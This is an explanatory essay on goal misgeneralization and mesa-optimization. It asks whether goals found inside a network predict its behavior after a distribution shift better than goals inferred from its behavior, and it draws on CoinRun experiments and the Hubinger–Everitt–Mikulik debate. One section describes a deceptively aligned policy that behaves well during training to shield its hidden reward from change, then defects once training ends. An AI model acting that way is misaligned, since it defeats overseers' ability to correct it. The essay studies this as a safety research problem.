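# Whether a Network's Internal Goals Predict Its Behavior in New Situations Better Than Goals Fitted to Its Behavior

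## What it means for a trained network to have a goal

Two neural networks can behave the same way at the end of training but differently in new situations. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained some networks only on levels with the coin at the far right end, and others on a mix that included a few levels with the coin somewhere else. On levels with the coin at the far right, both kinds of network run right, clear the obstacles and reach the coin. When the coin is somewhere else, networks trained only with the coin at the end usually run past it, while those trained on the mix are far more likely to collect it.

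Researchers disagree about what evidence would have given the best warning of this. Some would look inside each network for the goal it represents and uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research into the inner workings of networks, predicts that understanding a system's goals will improve forecasts of its behavior across many contexts. Others would infer a goal from what the network does, and expect forecasts based on that goal to be just as good. Still others think that such networks act from learned habits, and that goals of either kind explain little. Much of the dispute depends on what "goal" means and what would count as finding one.

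### Policies, rewards and two ways to fail

Most of the experiments come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning*). The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. Training pushes the policy toward a high total reward, often with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. In the cases relevant here, a neural network computes the policy.

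Many of these agents have two learned parts, an actor and a critic. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the actor as holding the policy and the critic as holding the value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but only the actor picks the moves.

A distribution shift is a change between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets later, and what the agent does after the change is called off-distribution behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the danger in terms of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two settings of the parameters may both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training reaches depends on the "inductive biases" of the architecture and training method, meaning the solutions they tend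 to favor, and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that fails in two ways. The agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a partner bot that always took the right order, so it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts competently toward any goal after the shift. When they instead gave it a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed the partner around every obstacle and received penalties that it could observe. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent after the shift but pursues something other than what its designers trained it for.

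Langosco and colleagues turn this distinction into a test that compares two explanations of an agent's path, τ. The first is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function R, weighted by a prior probability η(R), so that p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over all the candidate R. The second is a similar mixture of "devices", which are policies with no goal. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward after the shift but its path is still more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The test worked in a small grid world. A misgeneralizing path had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture (lower means more probable), while the path of a policy that got stuck had values of 72 and 69. The test requires someone to supply the candidate goals and their weights. In the grid world, there was one candidate for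 each accessible square. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in large environments a useful prior is hard to define and the sums soon become intractable.

Both definitions are about behavior. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that theirs does not require an internal representation of a goal, and Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can occur in a network that runs no optimization of its own. So the fact that an agent runs past the coin does not by itself show what is inside the network.

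### Goals fitted to behavior and goals inside the network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished two things that people may mean by a system's goal. One is the behavioral objective, the goal that the system appears to pursue. They define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. Leike and colleagues introduced the idea of a perfect version to describe the gap between the reward an agent trains on and the reward it seems to be optimizing. A plainer name for any goal inferred from behavior alone is "fitted goal."

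Leike and colleagues infer the goal from the agent's policy, which covers every situation, including those the agent has never met. A real observer has only a record of some behavior in some situations, so a fitted goal means little unless we know which behavior it was fitted to. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. A reward of 1 for reaching anything red fits the training record equally well. The observer could easily choose between the two after also watching the agent in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, but would by then have seen the behavior that the goal was meant to predict.

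It can also be too easy to fit a goal to a system's behavior. One could say that a bottle cap has the goal of keeping water in a bottle, because it does keep the water in. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any system, even a brick, maximizes a function that assigns 1 to what the system actually does and 0 to everything else. This function fits perfectly but is useless for forecasting, because writing it down requires already knowing what the system will do.

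The other meaning concerns how the network computes its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is such a search, through possible parameters for ones that perform well, and the network it produces may sometimes run a search of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta") and the criterion inside its search the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion produced good enough results in training, not one that a programmer wrote. Once training ends, the network's actions depend on the mesa-objective and no longer on the training objective, which is the main argument for looking inside the network.

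A network may also behave as if it had an aim without containing such a criterion. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hubinger suggested a possible example, OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at about professional level. The agents clearly behaved as if they were trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that they held a "grab bag of heuristics", with little search and no very coherent goal. A heuristic policy, in this sense, consists of learned rules that link observations to actions without evaluating outcomes. For example, a network can follow the rule "jump when a gap is near" without estimating where the jump will lead.

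Hubinger and colleagues' notion is narrow because it requires a search. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use a broader one in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They say a policy has internally represented goals if it regularly predicts the outcomes of its possible behaviors and picks behaviors that lead to outcomes it favors; those favored outcomes are its goals. Their straightforward example is PlaNet, an agent with a learned world model (a model of how its actions change its surroundings) and a learned reward model. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and scores the results. Their definition also covers a single network with no separate planning part, if its parameters and activity implicitly fill the same roles. They considered a stricter definition requiring an internal value, reward or utility function, but kept the looser one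 because they found it hard to specify what would count as such a function.

An internal goal, defined broadly enough to fit both accounts, is an evaluation of outcomes that a network represents and uses to choose its actions. A mesa-objective is the internal goal of a network that itself runs a search or some other optimization process. The broader definition is harder to apply because, without a search to identify, it takes judgment to decide whether some pattern of activity plays the role of a goal. A rich enough set of heuristics, some of them sensitive to what is likely to happen next, can be hard to distinguish from a goal.

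### Decodable, used, still used

A researcher who reports finding a goal in a network may mean that information about the goal can be decoded from the network, that the network uses this information to choose actions, or that it continues to do so after a distribution shift. The second and third claims each need evidence beyond what supports the one before.

The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's internal activity, such as the position of a coin from the activity of one layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) includes an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, and its output copies the second unit. Given 2, 3 and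 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j from the first unit without error, but changing that unit from 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9.

Changing the unit is an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change a network's internal activity to test whether its behavior changes as they predicted. They may remove a component (ablation), copy in activity from a different input (patching), or push the activity in a chosen direction (steering). Interventions on larger networks show the same gap. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe could best read a conversation partner's expertise at layer 8 of a language model, but interventions there had no effect, and effects began only near layer 36. That result comes from one model and 28 base conversations. Conversely, in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), patching some middle-layer activity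 in image models that count objects flipped the models' answers, even though probes recovered little about the count from that activity. So a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a goal.

In reinforcement learning, the critic is a learned evaluation of situations that anyone can read directly, but it can mislead a reader about the agent's goal. When Langosco and colleagues let an agent pass through the wall at the end of a level, the actor went through every time, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just short of the wall. A program's labels can mislead in a similar way. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described to Hubinger a maze program with a variable called "my_utility" that stood for the longest path and a "maximizer" that actually minimized, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger replied that the program's real objective is the negative of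 the labeled one, and that a tool that revealed the labels but not the workings could badly mislead a reader.

Even when altering part of a network changes its behavior, that change alone doesn't show what the part does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. After an ablation, other components can partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the part's own contribution with their response. They advise researchers to state in advance what operation the part is thought to perform, and to derive from it which downstream quantities should change and which should not.

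If researchers alter a network's internal record of where the coin is and the agent walks to the false location, the agent evidently uses the record. But it might be choosing among outcomes by whether they end at the coin, or it might be following a rule to step toward whatever registers as a coin. To tell these apart, researchers have to alter the evaluation itself so that a different outcome scores well. An agent that chooses among outcomes should then find its way to the new one, past obstacles that no simple rule would have covered.

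A network may switch to another mechanism on unfamiliar inputs, so the claim that it still uses a goal there needs separate evidence. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) proposes identifying the mechanism behind a model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then checking whether the model uses the same mechanism on an unfamiliar one. If it does, researchers predict that its answer is correct. This helps when nobody knows the right answer. It is less useful for predicting what a model will do, because the check requires running the model on the new input, which already shows what it does.

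### What "predicts better" has to mean

A fair comparison needs two forecasts of a network's behavior in the same situations, both made before the behavior occurs and scored by the same rule.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) train agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in mazes, then place each agent in mazes with two objects in pairings it did not train on. They use the training history to predict how often the agent will reach each object first and how often it will reach neither. They score each forecast by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the observed frequency of each outcome and q is the forecast frequency. A perfect forecast scores zero. If an agent goes to the red object in 90 mazes out of 100 and to the blue one in the other 10, a forecast of 80 and 20 percent scores about 0.04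 and an even split about 0.37. A forecast of 1 and 99 percent scores 3.8, because the measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Forecasts based on a network's internals or on a goal fitted to its behavior could be scored the same way.

Both forecasters should also use evidence from the same situations. If one reads internal activity from training situations only, the other should fit a goal to behavior from those situations only, because a few off-distribution choices can give a fitted goal a large, unfair advantage. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, limited their internal evidence in this way. They used a network's attention patterns (which parts of the input it draws on) on familiar data alone to forecast which rule it would follow on unfamiliar data. Their ablations showed that some patterns that predicted a rule actually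 suppressed it, so a forecast from internals can succeed without anyone having found the goal that the network uses.

Predicting behavior from a goal also requires knowing what the agent believes and what it can do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies an agent on a grid that may miss its target while acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid, so it decodes the agent's own map and judges the agent's moves against that. If only one of two competing forecasting methods has such a map, the difference in their scores reflects the map as well as the goal. The test situations also need to be ones where the candidate goals call for different actions. On a level with the coin at the far right, predictions based on "reach the coin" and "reach the end" score the same.

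## The view that the goal a network uses inside is the better predictor

If every training level has the coin at the far right, a network's behavior in training cannot show whether it is heading for the coin or for the end of the level. Researchers who favor looking inside the network argue that training behavior usually fits many goals equally well, as it does here. They also argue that if a network uses an internal goal to choose its actions, that goal helps cause its behavior both in training and after a distribution shift. A researcher who finds the goal can therefore rule out others that also fit the training behavior.

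Hubinger and colleagues made this case in 2019 for networks that run an internal search. Ngo and colleagues define a goal more broadly and apply similar reasoning to networks that have no separate planning part.

### From training behavior to the internal goal

Training selects a network for what it does, whatever computation lies behind it. Hubinger and colleagues write this as one choice inside another:

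θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, O_base for the training objective and O_mesa for the internal goal. A network with parameters θ follows the policy π_θ that scores best on its internal goal, and training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the training objective. O_mesa appears only in the second expression, so it affects performance in training only through the policy it produces. If two internal goals produce the same policy on the training levels, they score equally there, and only chance or the training method's inductive biases can favor one over the other.

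Knowing the training reward is not enough to tell which goal a network uses inside. In an example from the same paper, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A network that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will both press as often as they can. The ten-second delay does show that the reward comes from the lamp, but training selects networks by how often they press, so it may produce either one.

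*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a more practical case, an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different labels for adversarial code that would fool the engineer. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive general bounds on how well observed behavior can predict what an agent guided by a world model will do in new situations.

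The second step of the argument is that after training, a network's actions depend on its internal goal and no longer on the reward. Hubinger and colleagues expect that after a shift to new situations, a network that searches will pursue its mesa-objective more robustly than the training objective, "since its behavior is directly computed according to it." Search also helps a network handle new situations because it can pick an action for each one as it comes up, instead of relying on a learned rule to suit situations nobody has seen yet.

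They illustrate this with two imaginary cleaning robots. One maximizes the number of times it has swept a dusty floor, and the other maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner. Both clean well in training, so the goal "keep the floor clean" fits both robots' behavior. Later, when the first robot is able to scatter its dust back onto the floor, it does so in order to sweep again. The second finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Someone who knew the two internal goals could have predicted both actions, even though neither robot had done anything similar before.

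In this passage, Hubinger and colleagues compare the mesa-objective with the training objective, but a goal fitted to the network's behavior is harder to beat as a predictor. They hold that a searching network's mesa-objective determines its behavioral objective, so a goal fitted perfectly to everything the network would do should agree with the internal one. The internal goal predicts better only when the fitted goal is based on a limited record of behavior, which is all a real forecaster has.

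### Three networks in a corridor

A network's behavior in training can be consistent with several different goals, or with no goal at all. Consider a corridor of nine cells where, in training, the network always starts in cell 1 and the coin is always in cell 9. Network A plans toward the coin, Network B plans toward the right end of the corridor, and Network C has no goal and always presses right. All three walk from cell 1 to cell 9 in eight steps.

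Two tests change the corridor. In the first, the network starts in cell 5 and the coin is in cell 2. In the second, the network also starts in cell 5, but the coin is back in cell 9 and a barrier stands between cells 5 and 6. The only way around the barrier is a side passage that opens from cell 4, so the network has to step left before it can get farther right.

| Network | Training | Coin in cell 2 | Barrier, coin in cell 9 |
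|---|---|---|---|
| A, plans toward the coin | Goes right | Goes left | Gets around |
| B, plans toward the right end | Goes right | Goes right | Gets around |
| C, always presses right | Goes right | Goes right | Stuck |

Suppose an observer sees only the training runs and fits a goal to them that gives a reward of w for reaching the coin and 1 − w for reaching the right end. In training, both rewards come on the eighth step and add up to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the run is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, whatever the value of w, so every w from 0 to 1 fits the training runs perfectly.

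In the first test, the coin is three steps to the left and the right end is four steps to the right. If the first reward ends the episode, going left is worth 0.9² × w and going right is worth 0.9³ × (1 − w). The fitted goal predicts "left" only when w > 0.9 × (1 − w), or w > 0.9/1.9 (about 0.47). Nothing in training can determine whether w is above or below that threshold.

An observer who treats all values of w as equally likely gives "left" a probability of about 53 percent. If the network is A and always goes left, that forecast scores 0.64 on the Kullback–Leibler measure, where zero is perfect. A researcher who has found A's goal and gives "left" 99 percent scores 0.01, but one who mistakes B for A and makes the same forecast scores 4.6. If A and B are equally common, a researcher who always forecasts with 99 percent confidence has to identify the goal correctly about 85 percent of the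 time to beat the observer on average. Less confident forecasts would lower the accuracy required. So even where the argument is sound, an unreliable method of identifying goals could predict behavior less well than treating all values of w as equally likely.

In the barrier test, both rewards are in cell 9 again, so the observer predicts that the network will take the side passage, whatever the value of w. That is right for A and B but wrong for C, because the observer assumed that the network plans. Hubinger said on AXRP that behavior in training cannot distinguish a network that optimizes for an objective from one that gets the same results with a set of heuristics, though the two may generalize very differently. A researcher who looked inside C and understood it would see that it does not evaluate outcomes and would expect it to get stuck.

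A few runs with the coin in different places would settle most of this, and in a corridor they take almost no effort. But for one kind of network, observing more training behavior might never help. A deceptively aligned policy behaves well in training because it predicts that doing so will serve some other goal later. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that plans with an internal reward R while training rewards it according to R*. If it considers only the immediate payoff, it takes the action that scores best under R, gets a low reward, and training changes its parameters. If it plans over a long horizon, it takes the action that scores best under R* for as long as training lasts, which protects R from change, and then switches to the action that scores best under R. Adding more varied training levels would not expose such a policy, because it would behave well on those too.

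In an online discussion of the 2019 paper, co-author Vladimir Mikulik pointed out that a behavioral objective of maximizing paperclips is entirely consistent with playing along for a while and then defecting. A goal fitted to behavior can therefore be the correct one even in this case, but the training record gives no reason to prefer it to the harmless goal that fits equally well.

### Where a goal description breaks down

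In the same discussion, Mikulik argued that knowing a system's internal structure is useful even when the goal fails to predict what the system does. He was replying to the objection that a goal inferred from behavior might predict just as well after a shift. He wrote that describing almost any system as an agent with an objective means using a "leaky abstraction", one that works in some conditions and fails in others. Researchers who know only that a system looks as if it optimizes for X cannot tell when that description will stop working, because they do not know what makes it work. If they also know that the system evaluates X internally and acts on the result, they can look for places where the evaluation might lose its connection to the rest of the system.

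To plan toward the coin, for example, Network A needs something that locates the coin, a model of what "left" and "right" do, an evaluation that favors reaching the coin, and a way of choosing the plan that scores best. Suppose a researcher finds that the part that locates the coin responds to yellow, because every coin in training was yellow. The researcher can then predict that A will go to a yellow coin in cell 2 but ignore a blue one. If the network's model of movement doesn't include one-way doors, the researcher can predict that A will plan a route through one from the wrong side and get stuck. An observer who has fitted the goal "reach the coin" might suspect such failures from general experience with neural networks, but couldn't infer them from the fitted goal itself.

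Mikulik conceded that an internal goal will not predict behavior if the network's learned model of its environment fails to generalize. He counted this as support for his view, which predicts such failures. It supports his view only if researchers identify before the test which part of the network is likely to fail. Otherwise, they could blame nearly any wrong forecast on a broken world model, and no result could refute the claim that the network has a certain goal. Mikulik said he was not convinced that his rebuttal was correct, and that he mainly did not want to discard assumptions about internal structure before anyone had shown them to be unhelpful.

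Mikulik also proposed comparing the preferences that deep Q-network (DQN) agents reveal through their choices with those of agents trained by PPO, a method that adjusts the policy itself, to see which are more coherent. A DQN estimates how much reward will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate, so its learned evaluation determines the action directly, unlike a critic's. If using an evaluation to choose actions helps, the DQN agents' preferences should be more coherent. He was unsure whether a DQN counts as an optimizer, but the experiment does not depend on the answer.

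Mikulik's version of the view also does not depend on search. In another comment, he said he would happily drop the claim that learned agents are well described as optimizers, but he wanted to keep the claim that the goal a system pursues can differ from the criterion that selected it. He compared the study of such goals to neuroscience, where neuroscientists can study the brain processes that act as goals without first defining optimization.

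### When a network would have a goal to find

If most networks are like C, none of this helps much. Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical reasons to expect internal search in some networks but no trained examples, because they thought it would arise mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so training has no need to produce a search there. Rules become less attractive as situations multiply. The paper includes a toy model of this. Let P be the total optimization effort that training can spend, x the effort that the finished network spends on each situation, and f(x) the cost to training of building a network that can do that much. Training divides what is left among N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It then favors the x that maximizes

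(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². The best x is then N/2, up to a ceiling of 10, where building the search uses all of P. With two kinds of situation, the network should do 1 unit of its own optimization, with ten kinds 5 units, and with twenty or more the full 10. The authors say the model rests on many questionable assumptions. They also note that developers at the time used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favors a network of finely tuned heuristics.

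Compression favors learning to search, as variety in training does. A list of every turn in a long maze is longer than a general procedure for solving mazes, so a training method biased toward short programs might produce a search even if it trains on only one maze.

The toy model suggests that training in a single corridor should produce something like C, while training in corridors with many different obstacles would favor A or B. Moving the obstacles rewards planning, but it doesn't separate the coin from the right end. Variety can also narrow down the goal, but only if it separates the candidate goals, as moving the coin does. The internal view is therefore most useful when training varies the routes a network must take but keeps the candidate goals together, as in CoinRun with the coin always at the end.

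Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how much existing networks plan. They cite Guez and colleagues, who in 2019 found evidence that networks with no built-in planner can learn to plan, and can then solve harder problems than those they trained on. Ngo and colleagues expect internal goals to become more common, because planning makes good use of limited data and helps with long tasks. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a network a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

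### What the forecast depends on

Suppose a researcher studies a network that looks like A, finds an evaluation that favors reaching the coin, and forecasts that the network will go left when the coin is in cell 2. The forecast is reliable only if the network uses the goal, the goal still controls its actions after the shift, the goal's concepts apply to the new inputs, and the network's world model still works.

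If a probe can decode a goal that the network does not use, a forecast based on that goal fails. For example, C could contain an estimate of how close it is to the coin and still always press right. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the more basic assumption that networks store goals in internal states that probes can reach. It proposes that goal-directed behavior may emerge from an agent's interaction with its environment, with no explicit goal inside the agent. C is a very small example. It reliably reaches the right end because the corridor leads there, and a search for the goal inside the network would miss the effect of the walls.

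A network may also use more than one goal. Ngo and colleagues' definition allows for this, and they expect that several goals could interact in complicated ways in new situations. If a network gives some weight to the coin and some to the right end, a researcher who finds the coin goal still needs the relative weight, w, to predict which way the network will go. Here w is a property of the network's computation, and interventions might measure it even though training behavior could not.

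Even a goal that the network uses in training may not control its behavior afterward. Suppose a network plans toward the coin whenever it starts in cell 1 but presses right whenever it starts anywhere else. In training it behaves exactly like A, and interventions would confirm that its evaluation of the coin affects what it does. But from cell 5, it goes right. To predict this, the researcher has to find both mechanisms and whatever switches between them, and the second mechanism may never have been active on a training input.

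The condition about concepts is harder to check, because a researcher has to name what a network represents. A part labeled "coin" may respond to a round yellow object with a wall on its right. Every coin in training matched that description, but the coin in cell 2 does not, so the network's evaluation does not respond to it. Ngo and colleagues expect policies that generalize widely to do so by learning robust high-level concepts, in which case goals built from those concepts should carry over too. Their main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed instructions in French. This suggests that it had learned some representation of following instructions that works across languages. But the evidence is behavioral, so it does not identify what carried over or show how the same representation would respond to stranger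 inputs.

A faulty world model can make the forecast wrong even if the goal is intact. In training, A never needs to go left. If its world model wrongly predicts that pressing left does nothing, no plan will appear to reach the coin in cell 2, and A may stay where it is or wander off to the right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that understanding an agent's own model of the world helps to predict its behavior off-distribution, because it shows which decisions the agent would consider best. It adds that earlier results about predicting agents assume a fixed and known utility function, so a forecaster who has the right world model but the wrong goal can also be misled.

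A forecast can also fail when the network's world model improves. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that aims to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It cleans until it learns that the dirt still exists, then stops. Ngo and colleagues describe a related effect in a policy that plans as PlaNet does. A better model of the environment should reduce the policy's capability failures, but it may make goal misgeneralization worse if the reward model is biased, because the policy plans more competently toward the wrong outcome.

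Researchers can sometimes check a world model directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a language model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board that causally affects its predictions. These checks matter because all four failures can produce the same behavior in the corridor, with the network going right when it was predicted to go left. To find out which condition failed, a researcher would have to test separately whether the network located the coin, whether it predicted that going left would reach the coin, whether its evaluation favored that outcome, and whether changing the evaluation changed the move.

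## The view that a goal fitted to behavior predicts as well

Mikulik was answering an objection from Tom Everitt, who studies how an agent's objective shapes its incentives. In a 2019 comment on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Everitt accepted that a network might pursue something other than its training objective, but he doubted that it matters whether the network represents that goal internally or only behaves as if it had it. He argued, with an example of each, that a goal fitted to behavior can still predict well after a distribution shift and that an explicit internal goal can stop predicting. Everitt also co-authored the 2025 theorem by Bellot and colleagues on how well an agent's behavior can predict what it will do in new situations.

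### Predicting a system "whatever its innards"

Everitt's argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described several strategies for predicting what a system will do. People can work from its physical makeup, assume that it will function as its designers intended, or take the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), anything whose behavior people can predict and explain this last way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards."

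Dennett's example was the chess computer. The best ones had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so a human opponent did better by working out the best move and assuming the machine would play it. The opponent needs to know the rules and the aim of chess, but not how the program chooses its moves. Chess is an easy case for this strategy because everyone knows the aim in advance, whereas a trained network's aim is in dispute.

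Dennett, in *True Believers*, contrasted two views of belief that also apply to goals. On the first, whether a person has a belief is an internal fact, like whether the person has a virus, and an observer can guess at it from outside. On the second, it is more like whether the person has style or talent, and the answer depends partly on what the questioner is interested in. Researchers who look for goals inside networks treat goals much as the first view treats beliefs. Everitt could accept that such internal facts exist and had to deny only that forecasters need them.

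He gave the example of a tree, which behaves as if it were maximizing the sunlight its leaves absorb. That description helps to predict the tree's behavior even though nothing in the tree searches for the best arrangement of leaves. On Everitt's reading of Dennett, it makes no difference whether the tree or the evolution that produced it did the calculation. Everitt allowed that the location of the computation matters for consciousness and for some self-reflective skills that would be hard to work out in advance.

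How a tree produces its behavior can also matter for predicting what it will do in new conditions. Evolution set the tree's responses under past conditions, and the tree cannot recalculate them. Suppose a new kind of lamp makes seedlings bend toward it but gives off light that their leaves cannot use. The rule "bend toward the lamp" would then predict their growth correctly, and the goal of collecting useful light would not.

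The stance is also very permissive. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment, holds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent, and doubts that behavior can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. *Agents and Devices* (2018), which also starts from Dennett, is more optimistic. It compares goal-based and goal-free explanations of behavior, as Langosco and colleagues later did, and still counts a system as an agent if it switches goals only rarely. For forecasting, though, the main problem is telling which of the many goals that fit past behavior will also predict behavior in a new situation.

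### A game player that does not search

Everitt's first example was a DQN that has finished learning a video game. It chooses each action directly from its Q-function, its learned estimates of the reward each action will bring. It does not look ahead, and its parameters are frozen, so it learns nothing more. Even so, an observer can predict it well by assuming that it wants a high score. Everitt argued that this will remain true in new situations as long as the Q-function's estimates remain good there.

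A forecast based on the score can be right even when the network's estimates are quite imprecise, because only the order of the estimates affects the choice. Suppose that firing would lead to 10 points and dodging to 7. The network still fires if each estimate is off by less than 1.5 points, half the gap, as when it estimates 8.6 for firing and 8.4 for dodging. Small errors change the action only when the options are nearly equal in value. If every estimate is within e points of the truth, the chosen action is worth at most 2e points less than the best one.

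But "as long as the Q-function generalizes" is a large condition, because whether it will generalize is much of what a forecaster wants to know. An observer who assumes that the network's goal is a high score is also using knowledge of its training, not just its behavior. If every training level had put the points next to a flashing light, the goal "reach the light" would fit the same play, and the Q-values could be just as accurate in training whether they tracked the points or the light.

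Mikulik answered that the DQN may be a poor example of a network without an internal goal, because choosing the highest Q-value is a rudimentary form of optimization. Training adjusts the Q-function to match the rewards that followed, so if learning goes well, the function represents the agent's objective quite literally. He contrasted this with PPO, which does not require the policy to represent the score. Everitt replied that PPO might have been the better example.

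If the DQN has an internal goal, that goal may be the same as the fitted one, so the DQN's predictability is no evidence against looking inside. But the Q-function is hard to read as a goal, because it gives each action a single number that combines the value the network assigns to an outcome with how likely the action is to bring it about. A researcher who reads these numbers only in training situations may be unable to tell whether the points or the light produced them. Reading them in the new situation would show what the network will do, but that amounts to running the network and looking at its choice. For predicting what a DQN will do, an internal goal may therefore offer little advantage over a fitted one.

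A PPO agent fits Everitt's purpose better because its policy network need not contain any estimate of reward, even if the agent also has a critic. But PPO training does not rule out an internal goal, since the policy network might learn to evaluate outcomes because doing so helps it score well. To use a PPO agent as a counterexample, someone would have to show that it has no internal goal and that a fitted goal predicts its behavior in new situations.

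### A planner with a broken world model

In Everitt's second example, the internal goal is easy to find but predicts behavior poorly. The agent has learned a model of its environment and plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and explores the promising ones further. It acts on the estimated returns, so its mesa-objective is expected return. In new situations, the learned model may no longer fit the environment, and the plans that score best in simulation may achieve very little.

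Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel over a steep ramp and 6 for delivering it by a longer, safe route. In training, the floors were always dry and the ramp worked 95 percent of the time, so taking it earned 9.5 points on average. On a wet floor the ramp works only 30 percent of the time, so taking it earns 3 points on average, but the robot's model doesn't include water.

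| Forecaster's assumptions | Ramp | Long route | Forecast on a wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maximizes points and knows about water | 3 | 6 | Long route |
| Robot maximizes points and ignores water | 9.5 | 6 | Ramp |

The robot takes the ramp. A forecaster who assumes that it knows about water will get this wrong, whether they found its goal inside the network or fitted the same goal to its behavior on dry floors. In both cases they have the right goal but are wrong about what the robot expects to happen. So the example removes an advantage that the internal goal might have seemed to have, but it does not give one to the fitted goal.

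Mikulik took such failures as evidence for looking inside the network, and doubted that the behavioral view would predict any change after the shift. A defender of fitted goals could reply that Dennett's stance attributes beliefs as well as desires. The observer can therefore fit a desire and a belief together, "wants points, ignores water," and would then predict the ramp.

Fitting a goal and a world model together is harder than fitting a goal alone, because more pairs fit the same record of behavior. On dry floors, a robot whose world model leaves out water acts just like one whose world model includes it. Even after watching the robot take the wet ramp, an observer could not tell whether it predicts that it will stay upright or has a goal that doesn't penalize falling. A researcher with access to the world model could give it a wet floor as input and read the predicted outcome directly.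 But that test goes beyond the training situations, so a fair comparison would also let the observer see some behavior on wet floors.

Everitt guessed that most of the analysis in *Risks from Learned Optimization* would still hold without the distinction between internal and fitted goals. He thought that dropping the distinction might, if anything, call for more caution, since a network that never searches could still come to behave as if it had an unwanted goal. Mikulik agreed that most of the paper's later concerns also apply to networks whose behavior fits a coherent goal, and he welcomed attempts to separate the two ideas or drop one.

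### Looking for goals or asking how behavior generalizes

By 2021 the disagreement had grown into one about how to approach AI safety. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, who both worked on the CoinRun experiments, distinguished an objective-focused approach from a generalization-focused one.

The objective-focused approach, which they traced to Hubinger and colleagues, concerns the computation inside the network. Its proponents expect capable networks to run some kind of search guided by an explicit objective. In their view, developers then have to choose a training objective that rewards the right things and make sure the objective inside the network matches it.

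The generalization-focused approach, credited to Rohin Shah, does not require the network to have an objective. Developers have to get good behavior in training and then make sure that the network never behaves catastrophically on any input. A deceptive network with a hidden goal would violate the second requirement, but so would a network whose complicated heuristics lead it to keep acting competently toward a bad result.

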